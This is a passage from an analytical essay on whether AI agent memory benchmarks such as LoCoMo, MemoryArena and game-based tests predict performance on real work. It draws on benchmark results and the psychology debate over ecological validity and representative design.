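Rank correlations compare the full order of the methods, not just which one came first. The correlations below are calculated from Huang and colleagues' scores for the methods with results on all four benchmarks, nine for each Qwen model and eight for Gemma.

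| Pair of benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo and LongMemEval | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| LoCoMo and ALFWorld | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.21 |
| LoCoMo and BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| ALFWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.77 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

Methods rank largely the same way across the conversation benchmarks, but a method's rank on LoCoMo is a poor predictor of its rank on either agent task. With nine methods, a correlation has to be above about 0.70 or below about −0.70 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and none of the correlations between LoCoMo and the agent tasks is. The results are therefore little evidence that the rankings reverse on agent tasks, which would produce strongly negative correlations, but they also give no reason to use LoCoMo to predict how methods will rank on agent tasks.

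The order of the methods on the agent tasks also differs greatly between the two Qwen models. On LoCoMo, the order of the nine methods is almost the same for both models, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is −0.44 on ALFWorld and −0.46 on BigCodeBench-Hard. Some methods may suit one model better than the other, but much of the difference could also be noise, because with Qwen3-8B every method solved between 4 and 16 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. When the order on a test changes this much between two models from the same family, it can't be expected to match the order on LoCoMo. The low correlations between LoCoMo and the agent tasks therefore reflect a mixture of task type, model and luck, which Huang and colleagues' single runs don't separate.

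The long-range understanding questions in MemoryAgentBench are about detective stories, so they are closer to MemGround's subject matter than the rest of the benchmark. The graph did no better than average on them. With Qwen3-32B it answered 57.8% correctly, compared with 77.5% for page summaries, and with Gemma it came eighth out of nine. A graph of who is related to whom is useful for looking up a fact about a friend in a long chat, but it may be less useful when the answer depends on how a whole story fits together. The ranking of memory systems can therefore change even between two sets of questions about stored text, where no agent has to act.

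### When retrieving more makes an agent worse

Most memory systems have a setting for how many records to retrieve at a time. Huang and colleagues varied it from 1 to 20 on LoCoMo, using Qwen3-8B and four methods. All four scored higher with 20 records than with one, and their average rose with each increase. On ALFWorld, they used Qwen3-32B and five methods, and varied the setting from 1 to 5. Distilled strategies lost about seven points, or roughly nine tasks, between one record and five, and both kinds of plain search fell below the score with no memory. Of the five methods, only linked notes showed no clear drop.

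They propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input when producing the next token. In a LoCoMo prompt, the answer is somewhere in the retrieved records, and an irrelevant record does little harm because the model can ignore it. In an ALFWorld prompt, the current observation and the list of available actions matter most. The same would be true of the billing agent while it repairs a failing test. The error message is already in its prompt, and notes on five earlier repairs might draw it towards the wrong fix.

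Huang and colleagues measured where Qwen3-8B's attention went when it used embedding search to retrieve records. On LoCoMo, as the number of records grew, the share of attention on retrieved records rose from 5% to 66%, while the share on the surrounding task context fell from 34% to 10%. The shares changed less on ALFWorld, rising from 34% to 44% for retrieved records and falling from 19% to 17% for the task context.

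A drop of two percentage points in attention seems small for an effect that is supposed to make the agent fail several more tasks, although the question and action prompt also lost some attention. Huang and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-8B but the fall in success in Qwen3-32B, so they describe the two results as consistent rather than as a test. A better test would keep the number of records the same and change their content, for example by replacing four of the five with irrelevant text of the same length. If success fell just as far, distraction would be the likely cause; otherwise, the agent was probably following bad advice from the records.

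The harm also doesn't occur on all agent tasks. On BigCodeBench-Hard, every model solved more problems with keyword search, though Qwen3-32B improved only from 26 to 29. This may be because an agent can reuse code from a working solution to a similar problem, whereas a record of finding a mug in one kitchen may mislead it in another.

If no method is best everywhere, a developer might let software choose one for each question. Huang and colleagues trained such a selector on LoCoMo with Qwen3-8B. When the training and test questions came from the same conversations, the selector raised the score from 64.8%, the graph's result, to 67.1%. On new conversations it scored 64.9%, so what it had learned was almost no help there. A perfect selector would have reached 93%, so the methods evidently succeed on different questions.

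### What developers of memory systems test on

These results make the narrowness of existing testing more of a problem. Across 52 systems, LoCoMo and LongMemEval account for 62% of the 76 pairings of a system with a benchmark, with 29 and 18 pairings respectively. Since the two benchmarks rank methods in much the same order, a developer who adds LongMemEval to LoCoMo learns less about agent work than they might expect from a second test.

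None of the 52 systems had results on both a memory benchmark and agent tasks. This is partly because Huang and colleagues included only systems with memory benchmark results, which excluded those tested only on agent tasks, such as ReasoningBank, the source of the distilled strategies method. The survey therefore shows that developers who report memory benchmarks seldom check whether their results extend to agents, but it can't show that nobody tests memory on agent work. Of the 52 systems, 42 relied mainly on models from OpenAI's GPT family, so the published scores provide little evidence about other models.

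### Twelve complete systems

Huang and colleagues left Mem0 and Zep out of their main comparison because those products combine a storage method with their own rules for managing it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, compared twelve complete systems, including both of these, with two simpler baselines. They also found that the leader depends on the task:

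- On LongMemEval, Zep did best, with 48.0% of its answers judged correct. Zep keeps a graph of facts and marks old ones as no longer valid.
- On LoCoMo, MemOS had the most exact matches, at 11.5%.
- On DB-Bench, where an agent carries out a series of database operations, MemoChat completed the most tasks, at 55.4%. MemoChat keeps structured memos of the dialogue in the prompt.

MemoChat completed the most database tasks on DB-Bench but did poorly on the conversation benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of answer quality from LoCoMo and LongMemEval into one score out of 100. MemoChat got 28, while two graph systems, Zep and Cognee, got more than 84. A buyer who went by the conversation results would have dismissed MemoChat, even for database work. The winner on DB-Bench also depends on the measure, because the baseline that kept the full history in context had the most exact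 matches.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the systems that do best on a task are those that preserve the evidence it requires. A system needs a record of which version is current when a fact has changed over many sessions, and a record of what the agent did and in what order when the task is a chain of database operations. This explanation is consistent with which systems scored highest, but Zhou and colleagues proposed it after seeing the scores, and systems such as Zep and MemoChat also differ in many other ways.

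Huang and colleagues' experiments with single systems are more informative because they change only one component. LightMem can store a user's words verbatim or in compressed form. On LoCoMo, compression barely changed its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, which went from 38.9 to 38.6. On LongMemEval, a similar overlap score fell from 31.4 to 19.1. A developer who tested only on LoCoMo would conclude that compression does little harm. MemOS has a fast and a fine setting for writing memories, and the fast one scored much higher on LoCoMo (40.8 against 5.0) but slightly lower on LongMemEval (26.1 against 30.2). The two benchmarks therefore rank the methods fairly similarly overall but can still give different results for a particular design choice.

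Some results also show stable rankings. Zhou and colleagues ran six memory settings on LoCoMo with four different language models, and only one pair of systems swapped places. MemOS was the best memory system with all four. This matches the high agreement between the two Qwen models on LoCoMo, and suggests that results on conversation questions carry over to new models better than to new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues also report that MemOS and MemoryOS stayed near the top across all three benchmarks, so a good all-round choice may exist. However, MemOS's first author is also a co-author of this comparison.

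### Linked tasks in MemoryArena

Most agent benchmarks consist of separate tasks, which give an agent little reason to remember anything from one to the next. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena to fill this gap. It has 701 tasks, each divided into linked subtasks that the agent handles in separate sessions. Three of its five sets involve shopping for compatible products, planning a group trip, and searching the web under a growing list of conditions. The other two involve working through chains of results from mathematics papers and from physics papers.

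In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. Under the rules for the third purchase, a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one. An agent with its full history in context chose correctly. An agent using keyword search retrieved the rules but not the record of which soundbar it had bought, and it chose the low-profile mount. As with the billing agent and the whole-cents rule, the request doesn't resemble the record the agent needs.

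He et al. tested thirteen configurations, most with GPT-5-mini as the agent. The table shows the share of tasks that four of these configurations completed.

| Memory with GPT-5-mini | Shopping (150) | Travel (270) | Web search (221) | Mathematics (40) | Physics (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% |
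| GraphRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 23% | 60% |

GraphRAG, which searches a graph of the stored text, ranked below all the other twelve systems on web search except two in-context agents, but it tied for first on physics. It solved about 9 web search tasks and keyword search solved about 62, a gap well beyond chance. On physics it solved 12 of 20 tasks (60%), only four more than keyword search, and a lead that small could be due to chance.

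The thirteen configurations completed between 9% and 20% of tasks when averaged over the five sets. That average gives the 20 physics tasks the same weight as the 270 travel tasks, on which every configuration scored zero. If every task is weighted equally, keyword search is the best configuration, at about 11%. Only some of the physics results had success rates of 40% to 60%.

He et al. write that agents with "near-saturated" performance on benchmarks such as LoCoMo do poorly on MemoryArena, but they report no LoCoMo scores for these agents. Readers therefore can't tell how far any agent's score fell or whether the ranking changed. The best LoCoMo score for any method and model in Huang et al.'s results was 72%, which also doesn't fit the description "near-saturated". If every system did worse on MemoryArena by a similar amount, the ranking could stay the same, and LoCoMo could still be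 a good guide to which system to buy.

Poor memory is also not the only cause of low scores on MemoryArena. He and colleagues gave in-context agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to reach them. Success rose by 16 points from 26% in mathematics, but only from 6% to 11% in web search and by less than two points from 1% in shopping. With nearly perfect memory, the agents still failed most tasks, so planning and reasoning must account for much of the difficulty.

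The clearest change in rank in these studies comes from a second run with a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using only its context window, the agent completed 13% of shopping tasks and 6% of web searches. With MemoRAG, a system that combines a compressed memory with retrieval, it completed 1% of shopping tasks and 35% of web searches. These differences, about 18 fewer shopping tasks and 64 more web searches, are very unlikely to be due to chance.

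The cause of these changes in rank is less clear. A web search task produces about 122,000 tokens of history on average, and a shopping task about 42,000. He et al. argue that long histories overload an in-context agent, and that external memory then helps by leaving things out. If they are right, the length of the history might matter more than the kind of task. A company could then learn more from a game with histories as long as those of its own projects than from a short test set in an office.

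Huang and colleagues also ran their methods on part of MemoryArena, using Qwen3-8B. They tested two versions of keyword search, which used the same search algorithm but different code for writing and retrieving records. In mathematics, the benchmark's own version solved 6 of 40 tasks and theirs solved none. If the versions were equally good, a split of six to nothing would occur about 3% of the time. That isn't conclusive among so many comparisons, but it suggests that a method's rank may depend on details of how it was connected to the agent.

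### Evidence that game results carry over

The most encouraging evidence that models' ranks on games carry over to other tests comes from *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on six popular games, including platform, puzzle and story games. Models' ranks on several of the games correlate positively with their ranks on widely used benchmarks. *Ace Attorney*, in which the player is a defence lawyer looking for contradictions in testimony, correlates strongly with the language section of LiveBench, a general test of language models. This is relevant to MemGround because *No Case* also depends on comparing testimony.

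Reading testimony closely in a game and answering hard questions about language plausibly draw on some of the same abilities. But the final version of *lmgame-Bench* covers 13 models, and with that number a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to stand out clearly from chance. The analysis also leaves out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores vary too much. Such unstable scores can't predict much, but leaving them out means the correlations describe only the games with more stable scores.

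If training a model on a game improves it at another task, the two must share some skill, whereas a correlation between scores might only mean that newer models are better at everything. Hu, Huo and colleagues report in their *Lmgame Bench* slides that training on *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and on *Tetris* "improves diverse tasks". Both games mostly require planning a few moves ahead, with the whole board in view. The result therefore gives some support for using games to test planning, but little for using them to test long-term memory.

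The correlations compare whole language models, which differ in many abilities at once, rather than memory systems. They also relate game scores to scores on other benchmarks, not to performance on real work. Two memory systems attached to the same model differ much less than two models do, so a game could reliably separate a strong model from a weak one and still be no help in choosing between Mem0 and A-MEM.

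### Benchmarks and real work

The memory studies indicate that a system's rank on conversation questions is a poor guide to its rank on agent tasks. Whether a memory system helps at all can also depend on the task, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the studies ran the same memory systems on games and on real projects, so they don't show whether scores on games predict performance at work.

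The closest available comparison of games with programming is between ALFWorld, a text simulation similar to an adventure game, and the programming problems of BigCodeBench-Hard. The rankings of methods on the two agreed well with Qwen3-8B (correlation 0.77), not at all with Qwen3-32B (−0.08), and were if anything reversed with Gemma (−0.46). These results are too scattered to show whether rankings on games predict rankings on programming. A direct test would run the same memory systems on MemGround's games and on long coding projects like the billing software. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would need about 30 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

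## Whether a memory test has to resemble everyday use

Until someone tests the same memory systems on both games and real projects, extrapolating from one to the other depends on argument, usually about how closely the two resemble each other. A country-house mystery, for example, looks nothing like billing software. Psychologists argued for almost twenty years over whether a similar difference, between memorizing word lists and using memory in everyday life, matters when studying human memory.

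### The quarrel over everyday memory

In 1978 the psychologist Ulric Neisser opened the first International Conference on Practical Aspects of Memory by dismissing most of a century of laboratory work. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis group his complaints into three kinds. First, he argued that laboratories had discovered little, and that the laws they had established were obvious even to kindergarten children, who know, for example, that stories are easier to remember than unrelated words. Second, he said researchers had ignored practical questions, such as why people forget appointments. Third, he objected that their experiments used settings and materials that hardly anyone encounters in daily life, so the results probably wouldn't hold there.

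Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, answered Neisser with a parable about an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members reject test tubes and study rising dough in bakeries. They argued that he had confused using lifelike methods with getting results that generalize. Everyone agrees about whether studies with both or neither are desirable, so the dispute is about studies that have only one.

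Their example of a lifelike study from which researchers learned little is based on a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia. The investigator counted events such as his wife posting a card, and about three months later he asked her how often each of 27 events had happened. She did better than people who hadn't been on the trip. Their examples of useful laboratory research are more impressive. Experiments had shown that people can repeat back fewer words when the words take longer to say. Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones, so two researchers predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse on the digit-memory part of IQ tests but not on the other parts. Field data confirmed their prediction.

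Banaji and Crowder also point out that real situations differ enormously, so a study in one may not apply to another. This is probably their most useful point for benchmark designers. A memory test built inside one electricity company's repository would look realistic, but a hospital couldn't assume that the results apply to its triage agent.

*On the demise of everyday memory*, one of the replies published in January 1991, objects to the comparison with chemistry because living beings, unlike chemicals, choose and change their situations. Software agents also do this to some extent. An agent playing *No Case* decides which fragment to open next, whereas a model that reads a role-play log decides only what to keep in its summary. A test that removes such choices may miss much of what goes wrong in real use.

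Kvavilashvili and Ellis think the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Neisser never proposed giving up laboratory experiments, and by 1988 he was praising the newer ones. Kvavilashvili and Ellis divide "ecological validity", the usual name for the subject of the dispute, into representativeness (how far a study resembles daily life) and generalisability (how far its results explain daily life), and they consider generalisability more important.

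A memory test that doesn't resemble everyday use can still produce findings that apply to it, such as the benefit of spreading out practice. In an 1897 experiment with nonsense syllables, recall was three times as good after 24 repetitions over twelve days as after 24 over three days. Later studies found the same benefit for multiplication facts in classrooms and for postal workers learning to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis add that such cases are relatively few, partly because laboratory researchers seldom check whether their findings hold elsewhere.

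Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) reproduces Mitchell's analysis of 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results, in which agreement varied from one branch of psychology to another. It therefore isn't safe to assume as a general rule that results from artificial, controlled settings will transfer, or that they won't.

### Remembering more or remembering correctly

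Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy*, argue that the debate between real-life and laboratory memory research mixed up the questions of what to study, how to study it and where. The answers tend to go together in practice, but a researcher can study eyewitness memory in a laboratory. The paper argues that a disagreement about what memory is underlies all three questions.

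Laboratory researchers mostly treated memory as a storehouse. They gave people a list, counted the items recalled and often ignored wrong answers. Someone who remembered HAT and forgot GUN got the same score as someone who did the reverse. This scoring would be absurd for a witness in court, where what matters is whether the account matches what happened. A witness who says less but gets it right may be the better one.

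The two approaches can rank agents differently. Suppose ten pricing rules are in force on the billing project and someone asks two agents to list them. The first lists six rules, all correct, and the second lists nine correct rules plus three that the developers have abandoned. The second agent finds more of the current rules, but only 75% of its list is correct, compared with 100% of the first agent's. If the list goes straight into the invoicing code, the company should probably prefer the first agent, because the gaps it leaves are visible.

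Memora penalizes obsolete facts, which moves it towards measuring accuracy, and a game could apply the same kind of penalty. This part of the complaint about laboratory tests therefore doesn't depend on whether a test resembles everyday use. In their response to commentators, Koriat and Goldsmith agreed that the distinction matters regardless of one's position in the debate over everyday memory.

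### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik had asked, more precisely, why his colleagues took such care in choosing the people they tested and so little in choosing the situations they tested them in. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, illustrates this "double standard" with studies of how well people judge character. A researcher might have several hundred judges all assess the same person, then report how accurately people judge others in general. Clark later found the same mistake in language experiments, where researchers drew general conclusions from a small sample of words.

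Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a study he published in 1944, in which an experimenter followed a student through her ordinary days for four weeks. At random intervals, the experimenter had her stop and estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, collecting 180 situations in total. The results could support conclusions about the situations in her life, but not about other people, because she was the only participant.

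Experimental psychologists objected that nobody could sample situations in general, or even draw a random sample of rat mazes. Hammond answered that the researcher first needs a theory of mazes, meaning a list of the features that would change the result if ignored. The feature Brunswik proposed was uncertainty. In the mazes of the 1930s, one path always led to food and the other never did, but few paths outside the laboratory are that reliable.

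A theory of this kind for agent memory might include how often facts change, how long an agent goes before it needs them, and how closely a request resembles the record it calls for. Brunswik's "ecological validity" is a suitable measure for the last of these. He used the term more narrowly than Neisser did, to mean the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Many memory systems use similarity of wording as a cue to which records are relevant. A designer could measure how well that cue works in a game and on a real project. If it works much better in the game, the game overstates how well systems that search by similarity would do on the project, even if the game looks realistic.

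Brunswik also warned that experimenters separate things that occur together in life. An important decision on a software project usually leaves traces in the code, the tests and later discussions, but a game's author can choose to mention a vital clue just once. An agent that misses the clue may have a weakness that ordinary work seldom exposes.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, admitted that carrying out representative design in full would be "a formidable task in practice" and expected researchers to settle for hybrid designs. Psychologists rarely meet the standard even when sampling people, as Dhami and colleagues note, because they mostly test whichever students are available. A benchmark that falls short of it can still be useful, but its designers need some other reason to generalise from its results.

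### What an artificial test can establish

Some conclusions don't require a test to resemble anything. Mook made the case in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), which Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), themselves laboratory psychologists, call "particularly elegant". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who dismiss an experiment as artificial assume that it was meant to predict behaviour in some real setting.
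2. Many experiments have another purpose. Some test whether what a theory predicts for the laboratory happens there. Others show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.
3. For these purposes the setting needn't be realistic. It only has to be one to which the theory applies, or one in which the thing really happened.
4. When researchers do want to generalise, an artificial setting can even strengthen the case, for instance if an effect appears where conditions are against it.
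5. Artificiality alone is therefore no reason to reject a study. The critic has to show that its conclusion depends on resemblance.

Mook's example is Harry Harlow's work in which infant monkeys chose between "mothers" made of wire mesh and of terry cloth. No monkey faces that choice in the wild, but the monkeys' preference for cloth was still evidence against the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them.

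A memory benchmark can test a theory about why agents make errors even if its tasks don't resemble everyday use. Suppose a developer believes that agents act on outdated facts only because the newer ones have dropped out of the context window. A model with the whole conversation in its context window should then get the current facts right. On StateMemBench, such a model got most of the questions wrong. The dialogues were synthetic, but the theory applies to them too, so there must be at least one other cause of error.

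MemGround's results also provide evidence against a vendor's claim that adding a memory system never hurts, because Mem0 lowered GPT-5.2's score on the role-play logs by 3.4 points. A second run might reverse that difference, but the test's artificiality doesn't weaken the evidence.

*The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) objects that tests in abstract environments generalise only to abstract realities. This objection is stronger when a theory passes a test than when it fails one. A clear counterexample from any setting refutes a theory that is supposed to cover all settings, but success with synthetic dialogues does not show that the theory holds in an office.

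Mook's defence doesn't cover MemGround's broadest conclusion, that current systems struggle to maintain coherent long-term memory, because that conclusion is about what usually happens outside the three games. Showing that something can happen also doesn't help a buyer much, since a buyer mostly wants to know how often it will happen.

### From failure in a game to failure at work

People often argue that a model that fails at a simple game will surely fail in real use, which is harder. This argument tacitly assumes that the game isolates an ability that real use also requires, and tests that ability in an easier form.

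A memory test that doesn't resemble everyday use can sometimes still predict failures there. In a text game, for example, a player might start with seven arrows and fire three. If the game reports each shot and the model still gives the count as seven, it has lost track of a number despite being told every change and having little to distract it. A billing agent might have to convert 40 price tables from whole cents to thousandths of a cent over several days. It has to remember which tables it has converted, because converting one twice would make the prices a thousand times too high. This also requires keeping track of changes, but with more items and more distraction, so the failure with the arrows is a good reason to worry. There is less reason to worry if each table is labeled with its unit, since the agent could then check instead of remembering.

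The premise is false for guessing filenames in *Type Help*. An agent that guesses badly will score poorly however good its memory is, but on the billing project it could list the files in the folder. Real use is easier than the game in this respect, so bad guessing in the game is no reason to expect the agent to do badly at work.

If a game tests another skill besides memory, its scores can obscure how well an agent remembers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent must both remember earlier clues, which it does 80% of the time, and guess a filename, which it gets right 40% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of attempts and fails in 68%. It forgets clues in 20% of attempts, which make up only 29% of the failures. In the other 71%, it remembered the clues but guessed wrong. The game with the arrows involves no guessing, so nearly every failure would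 happen because the agent lost track.

"Simple" and "harder" are also judgements about what people find difficult. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up*, gives an example from GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. Human experts outperformed non-experts by a wider margin on the most difficult questions than on the easier ones, but the language models of the time scored about the same on both. Those models are now old and the example concerns science, not memory, but it is a reason to measure which of two memory tasks is harder for a model instead of relying on human judgement.

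### From success in a game to success at work

An agent succeeds in the invented game with filenames only if both its memory and its guessing work, so a failure could come from either. Success in a demanding game can therefore be stronger evidence of remembering than failure is of forgetting, provided the agent couldn't reread the clues or recall the plot from its training data.

To infer from success in the game that an agent will succeed at work, we must also assume that the game included every demand the work will make, in at least as hard a form. Suppose an agent correctly reports which of twenty supplies a party still has, after each has changed several times over a long log. If someone asks, it will probably also know which unit to use for prices after the unit has changed once.

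At work, an agent often has to recall information that nobody has asked about. When the developer requests a discount feature, the agent has to realise that an earlier decision applies. Psychologists study a similar problem in people under the name prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later without a reminder. Neisser's forgotten appointments are an example. Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe studies in which participants had to make a phone call or send a postcard at an agreed time. An agent could answer every question about a role-play log and still be poor at remembering things unprompted. *Type Help* comes somewhat closer to testing this, because during play the agent has to notice without being asked that an old clue explains a new filename.

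### How games differ from open-ended use

Several features of games make their scores a biased guide to work, and not always in the same direction:

- A fixed story: most details matter, so an agent that saves everything saves mostly useful material. This makes good scores look too good. But mystery writers also mislead their readers on purpose, which colleagues seldom do, and this makes bad scores look too bad.
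- A known goal: an agent in a detective game knows from the start that it is reconstructing a case and can take notes accordingly. In week one of the billing project, nobody knows that week three will bring a discount feature. Games therefore probably overstate how well an agent chooses what to record.
- Explicit questions: a question tells the agent that something in its memory matters and supplies search terms. This again favours the agent, particularly if its memory system searches by similarity.
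- One session: nothing has to survive a restart, which makes remembering easier. It may also make memory systems look less useful than they are, because the in-context baseline never loses its history between sessions.
- Consistent facts: a game like *No Case*, in which old statements stay true, will tend to understate the advantage of systems that update their records. The bias is smaller in *Type Help*.
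- No cost for remembering private things: a system that stores everyone's secrets can only gain from it in a murder mystery. One that declines to record a person's illness or debts might lose points, although a company could have good reason to choose it.

Most of these differences make success in a game look more transferable to work than it is. But an agent at work can get help that it wouldn't have in a game. The billing agent can ask a developer, search the repository or run a test that fails on a wrong price, and a customer may complain about a wrong invoice. With such help, an agent with a mediocre memory could do acceptable work, so a low score in a game may overstate the trouble the agent will cause.

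### Evidence closer to real use

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an assistant's daily work than the games are. In its 161 tasks, such as making reservations and placing orders, a user returns after earlier sessions with changed preferences or unfinished business. An agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, gives a satisfactory answer and calls the right tools in the right order.

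The best of the five models, Gemma4-31B-IT, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of the tasks (126) and all three times on 48% (77). The second figure matters more to a customer who wants the booking to be right every time.

Agents' most frequent error was leaving out a tool call, usually a check such as looking up a customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents assume what they learned in earlier sessions is still true. If so, *No Case* rewards the habit that causes these errors, because its old testimony never goes out of date. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from which calls were missing, and agents might skip the same checks for a new customer. Running the tasks again without the earlier sessions would help show whether those sessions cause the omissions.

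*MOMENTO* can't show what people ask deployed assistants to remember, because another language model plays the user. Merin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't always behave like real ones. Memora's users are simulated too. Fodor cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks when adopting or developing language models. Most doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks, and they found it hard to relate the questions to what customers needed. The interviews are evidence of how much people who use benchmarks trust them, but not of what any assistant stores.

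Estimating the size of the biases in games requires observing assistants in use, though one can argue about their direction without it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks can measure a system's immediate output but not what happens once people rely on it, and they recommend field testing. Useful field data on memory would include how often an assistant saves information, what kind of information it is, how often anyone needs it again, and how often it is out of date by then.

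Using Brunswik's method, a company could stop its billing agent at 180 random moments and record whether the next step depended on anything from an earlier session. If it did at 18 of those moments, the true rate would probably be between about 6% and 15%. Eighteen examples would still be too few to show which demands on memory come up most often.

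## How designers can justify a small set of tasks

Designers seldom have this kind of field data when they publish a memory benchmark, so they need other reasons for their choice of tasks. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language-model benchmarks is the best record of the reasons designers usually give.

### What benchmark papers usually offer

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each benchmark, they recorded how its authors defined the subject, chose the items, scored the answers and supported their claims.

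| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked items from it, at least for some items | 55.2% |
| Authors drew at least some items at random from such a range | 17.1% |
| Authors used only data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Tasks were complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Authors offered evidence of validity | 53.4% |
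| Authors compared results with other benchmarks of the same thing | 35.2% |
| Authors gave a human score | 32.4% |
| Authors used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The paper also reports that 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting, but according to its codebook, most of these were benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 benchmarks, about 5%, compared their scores with results from a more realistic setting.

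The reviewers also checked whether the claims fitted the authors' own definition of the subject, and found that they did in 435 cases and didn't in 18. But authors who define their subject broadly can pass this check while claiming a great deal. MemGround would probably pass, since Ding and colleagues set out to measure long-term memory and draw conclusions about it.

On coverage, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state what their definition of the ability being measured leaves out, measure its parts separately, choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and explain each step from the definition to the task. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

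They also argue that a small, well-designed set of items can be more valid than a large one. This could justify a benchmark with three games, but only if its designers can show they chose the games well.

### Reasons that come from the design

The weakest justification is to state which domain the benchmark is meant to cover and what it excludes. For example, designers might write that their benchmark covers text-only tasks that an agent finishes in one session, and excludes deleting information on request. A hospital would then know that the scores aren't meant for its triage agent. Such a statement takes little effort to write and gives critics a specific claim to check. It isn't evidence that the tasks represent the domain, since anyone can write such a statement about any set of tasks.

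Choosing tasks from a list and explaining the choice is a somewhat stronger justification. The designers could list every text game that takes at least two hours and keeps a complete record of its own state, and explain why they chose these three. Readers could then see the alternatives and judge whether the designers had favoured games that models play badly. They still wouldn't know how models would do on the other games, and MemGround's scores suggest that performance could vary a good deal. Ding and colleagues give a reason for each game but don't list the candidates.

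A demand map, like the earlier table of eight demands, shows which failures a benchmark could detect. Its blanks are the most reliable part, because if no task requires an agent to delete anything, no score can show whether it deletes what it should. A full mark is less informative, because a task can contain a demand that hardly affects the score. Assigning the marks also takes judgement, so at least two people should do it independently. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers classified the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

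Designers can offer all three of these justifications before any model has taken the test, so none of the three can show that the scores behave as the design predicts.

### Reasons that come from the scores

A designer needs both convergent evidence, which is agreement between a test and other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement, or none, with tests of different abilities. Suppose that memory systems rank in much the same order on *No Case* as on another test of putting events in sequence. This suggests that the game measures memory for sequence, but if the systems also rank the same way on logic puzzles with every clue on the page, the game may mainly measure deduction.

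Ding and colleagues report no comparison with another memory test, but their scores allow a small check within *No Case*. The game measures temporal associative memory in two ways, through questions and through ordering fragments. Across the five models without a memory system, the two measures agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The measures diverged when GPT-5.2 used A-MEM or Mem0. Both systems raised its question score, but the share of fragment pairs in the right order fell from 15.9% to 9.1% with A-MEM and to 2.3% with Mem0.

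The percentages are consistent with a total of 44 pairs, so GPT-5.2 ordered seven pairs correctly on its own, four with A-MEM and one with Mem0. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. If it persisted over more runs, whether these systems help with temporal associative memory would depend on the measure used.

Even strong agreement between tests doesn't show that the shared ability matters in use. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological tests written for people. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, in line with the theory behind the tests. But the models' rankings on the tests didn't match their rankings by behaviour on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

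Predictive evidence addresses this directly by comparing scores with an outcome in real use, such as how many wrong invoices each memory system produces. Reynolds warns that such studies often mistake the number of tasks for the sample size, which is actually the number of systems. Each system has only one benchmark score, so testing one system on 400 tasks can't show whether the score predicts success.

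This is the strongest kind of justification for a buyer whose work resembles the work in the study. But it may not show why the score is predictive, particularly if the systems run on different models, and the result may not hold at another company or for the next version of the software.

### Why sound studies may not form a chain

A designer might hope to assemble a justification from separate studies, with one linking games to recall and another linking recall to good work. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically support the inference that joins them:

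Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr means that the evidence is sufficient for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the argument that makes the first inference and then the second. Reynolds acknowledges that Kane's framework can already accommodate this problem. He adds a procedure for finding it. Wherever two studies are supposed to connect, he compares the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

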